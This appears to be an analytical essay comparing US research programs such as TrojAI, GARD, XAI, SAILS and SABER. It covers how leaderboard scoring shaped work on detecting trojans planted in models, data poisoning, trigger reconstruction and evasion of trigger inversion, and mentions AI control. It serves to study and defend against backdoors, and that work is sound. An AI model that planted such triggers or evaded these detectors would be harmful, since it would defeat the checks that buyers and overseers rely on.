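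Suppose an evaluator trains a face recognition model on photographs of 1,000 people and sets aside photographs of 1,000 others. An attacker then tries to tell which of the 2,000 people were in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack is right 70% of the time on an ordinary model and 55% on a defended one, so the defense has removed three quarters of the attacker's advantage. But if someone publishes an attack next month that is right 68% of the time on the defended model, the earlier score will have been a poor measure of the model's safety. GARD had the same weakness, since its scores also depended on the attacks in the test.

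A TrojAI score also depended on the choice of trojans, as the October 2024 language model round showed. TrojAI differed in that each verdict on a model was definitely right or wrong under the program's rules.

Explanations are harder to score because there are no obvious correct answers to compare them with. DARPA called measuring their effectiveness "a research challenge in its own right". It asked XAI teams to propose their own measures at first, and planned to pay psychologists to build a computer model that predicts which explanations work.

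Planted trojans can supply some of the missing correct answers. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 contest on interpretability, the study of how to make a model's workings understandable to people. The organizers planted 16 trojans in an image classifier, and entrants tried to produce pictures that revealed the triggers. The organizers then showed the pictures to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options.

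TrojAI's researchers entered FEUD, a tool that reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and uses an image generator to make it look more natural. It had the second-highest average recognition rate. For a clownfish trigger, 92% of participants chose the right answer, but for a wood-grain texture only 5% did, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. FEUD's average over the 12 triggers with reported results was about 45%. A sponsor can therefore test some kinds of explanation by planting something for them to explain. This test covers much less than XAI's goal of helping an analyst decide when to trust a system.

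### How often the programs could keep score

The U.S. Army Research Office planned to test TrojAI submissions up to once a week, but in practice NIST accepted about two a day from each team. GARD's schedule had eight evaluations in four years, including five less formal ones in the middle of a phase.

DARPA's XAI program shows why scoring is slower without an answer key. DARPA planned three kinds of test for the program's explanations. Developers could run automated checks as often as they liked and pay online workers to judge the explanations about once a month. Once a year, people would do more complex tasks with the finished systems. The automated checks were the easiest to repeat, but only the tests with people could show directly whether an explanation helped someone make a better decision.

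GARD had correct labels but still scored teams less often than TrojAI, probably in part because its tests were more realistic. DARPA wanted at least one test in the physical world in each of the three phases, and setting up cameras, signs and stickers for every team twice a day wasn't feasible. TrojAI's synthetic images avoided that work. DARPA also promised GARD teams ample notice of the scenarios, so they would know more about the test in advance than a team facing a completely secret one.

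GARD's scores were harder to interpret as well. The two main measures were

share recovered = ( M − P ) / ( N − P )

improvement over baseline = ( M − P ) / ( B − P )

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defense. B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new one.

Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.10. An existing defense raises it to 0.34, and a new one raises it to 0.70. The new defense recovers 0.60 of the lost 0.80, a fraction of 0.75, which is 2.5 times as much as the existing defense recovers (0.24). For images, DARPA's targets for these two measures were more than 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third. The new defense would meet the second-phase targets but not the third-phase ones.

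The improvement score depends heavily on how well the existing defense works. In the example, the existing defense recovered 30% of the lost accuracy, so even a perfect new defense would score only 3.3. DARPA's final target for sound and video was a score above 100, which a team could reach only if the existing defense recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy.

DARPA may have expected such weak baselines for sound and video, because researchers had studied those media much less than images. DARPA also said that evaluators should consider the type of attack and the amount of computation involved when judging whether a team had met a goal. TrojAI's pass mark was simpler because it did not depend on any existing defense.

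### Did the scoring steer the research?

The founding documents can't show how researchers responded to a test, so the evidence for the last step comes mostly from TrojAI. Reese and colleagues write that "a lot of effort went in each round to tuning" the detectors, which made the early detectors less general. They also say that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the program did little work on advanced ones. Both observations fit the argument, as does the failure of the language model detectors when the test team replaced memorized responses with more varied ones.

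But the scoring was only one influence on the research. The call had already excluded methods that inspect training data. The funded teams also published work that earned no leaderboard credit, including studies of how to evade trigger inversion.

TrojAI influenced the field, and IARPA also changed the program in response to developments there. Meta's release of its Llama models made the language model rounds possible, and growing interest in repair led to the mitigation rounds.

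The contests outside the program are a better test because they kept the same threat but changed the task. In 2022, when plenty of labeled networks were available, the winner of the main detection track used simple weight statistics. In 2023, the winning team for the smaller model searched for phrases that forced known outputs. In 2024, the leading entries compared five sibling models with one another.

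The contests all used the word "trojan", but the winning methods changed with what the organizers supplied and scored. This is fairly strong evidence that the test format steers research, and weaker evidence that the name does. The comparison is imperfect because the 2022 contest used image networks and the later ones used language models, but a method that compares five sibling models would make little sense if the organizers hadn't supplied them.

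DARPA seems to have worried about the same effect in GARD. It required defenses that cover whole classes of attack and planned to test them in varied scenarios. But the tests could use only published attacks, and the funded teams were not to invent new ones for their research. TrojAI had a similar rule. In both programs, a team could do well by preparing for the attacks in the literature, even if a new attack would get past its defense.

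### GARD's plans for backdoors

GARD was broader than TrojAI, but its plans also included backdoors, so the two programs overlapped. DARPA encouraged the GARD teams to defend against backdoors planted by data poisoning. It scheduled backdoor attacks for the second phase, which was to begin a year after the program's planned start in December 2019. TrojAI's third round took place in December 2020, so on that schedule both agencies would have been testing backdoor defenses at about the same time.

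DARPA also wanted GARD to leave behind a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations", with a library of published attacks and the program's defenses, so TrojAI was not unusual in planning to share its tools. These plans make it risky to credit TrojAI alone with the growth of backdoor research after 2019, although they don't show what GARD went on to test or release.

GARD aimed to keep a system working under attack, and its defenses could cover the training data, the learning process and the sensors. TrojAI was meant for a buyer who had only a finished model and wanted to know whether it contained a trojan before using it. Backdoors were also just one of many threats GARD addressed, while every TrojAI round was about them. TrojAI was therefore the more direct source for a researcher who wanted several hundred labeled trojaned networks.

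### What four programs cannot separate

TrojAI differed from the other programs in more than its target, so comparing them can't show why it was influential. The reason may have been its focus on a specific threat, its public leaderboard, IARPA's funding it for longer than planned, or the fact that it was running when language models took off. Even if each of these factors could take only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and four programs can cover at most four of them.

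The founding documents give little basis for comparing funding. DARPA had not fixed the size of GARD's awards in advance, and the TrojAI call gives numbers of researchers instead of a total budget. The programs' schedules are easier to compare. XAI was to run from 2017 to 2021 and GARD from late 2019 to late 2023. IARPA had planned two years for both SAILS and TrojAI, but TrojAI's research teams worked until December 2024. Those extra years may account for some of TrojAI's visibility.

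SAILS is the closest match to TrojAI and the hardest case for the argument. IARPA ran it at the same time as TrojAI and named its attacks at least as precisely as it named trojans. SAILS also had planned rounds and containers. It did not become as well known as TrojAI, so a named threat and repeated scoring are not enough to create a visible line of research.

There are several possible explanations. The announcements describe only plans, so the program may have changed a great deal or never run in that form. If the rounds never happened, we can't learn from SAILS what such rounds do. The tests would also have been harder to run. A privacy defense may change how a model is trained, so an evaluator might have to train new models for each submission and then attack them, while NIST could run every detector on the same stored models. IARPA's stated aim was also fairly broad. According to MeriTalk,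 it was to "establish and explore a science of security" for privacy weaknesses in AI.

The comparison also does not show a general difference between the two agencies, because DARPA and NIST had run scored common tasks in speech and language for decades before IARPA used the format in TrojAI. DARPA pointed XAI applicants to existing test problems from NIST and from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. It also asked for problems general enough to suit several approaches, so that each team's method would not be tested on a problem made for it, as the backdoor defenses of 2018 had been.

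The contrast therefore applies only to these programs on the trustworthiness of AI. The difference between TrojAI and XAI is the most convincing because it has a clear cause. A test team can plant a trigger and check a detector's answer by computer, but it needs people to find out whether an explanation is useful. TrojAI differs from GARD mostly in emphasis.

### Programs that followed

Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seemed to be "ending too soon", but that other DARPA and IARPA programs, which they don't name, were "looking to pick up where we are leaving off". The programs the two agencies have announced overlap with TrojAI in different ways, but none of the announcements describes a program devoted to hidden triggers.

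IARPA started related work on language models while TrojAI was still running. In its *BENGAL BAA* (2023), it asked teams to find and measure the ways these models can be attacked or fail. IARPA compared the intended tools to virus scanners, which is close to TrojAI's idea of inspecting a model before use. But each BENGAL team had to draw up its own list of threats within a chosen area, whereas in TrojAI, IARPA chose the threat and the teams looked for ways to detect it.

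In April 2025, Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, described what the agency might study after TrojAI. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that he wanted to understand hallucinations and the unintended effects of skewed training data. He also wanted to be able to train models on classified data without the models revealing it to anyone who asks in the right way. That last problem is closer to SAILS than to TrojAI.

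A year later, IARPA (2026) released five AI programs for extracting information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online videos. The announcement presents them as tools for intelligence work and doesn't mention AI security. IARPA may have other plans, but these five programs don't appear to continue TrojAI.

DARPA's SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is closer to TrojAI. DARPA wants it to produce an exemplary "red team", a group that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA lists data poisoning, patches that fool a model, and model theft among the known risks. It says researchers have usually tested such attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

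Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's program manager, is particularly concerned about an adversary who combines several methods. DARPA quotes him as saying that researchers have not fully explored how such combinations could "cause real harm on the battlefield". SABER's red team would fill one of TrojAI's gaps, since TrojAI funded no team to attack the detectors. But a red team working on deployed systems can't easily produce thousands of cases with known answers, so its results would be harder to rank on a leaderboard.

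In June 2026, DARPA (2026) described a program called AI Forge. It covers three priorities from the White House's AI Action Plan: interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, which means keeping AI systems within limits set by humans even if the systems misbehave. University researchers will lead the projects, and DARPA wants to give them access to the models and computing power of leading AI companies. The priorities are broad properties, much as explainability was in 2016. Planted triggers could still provide test cases for some of this work, as they did in the 2024 interpretability contest.
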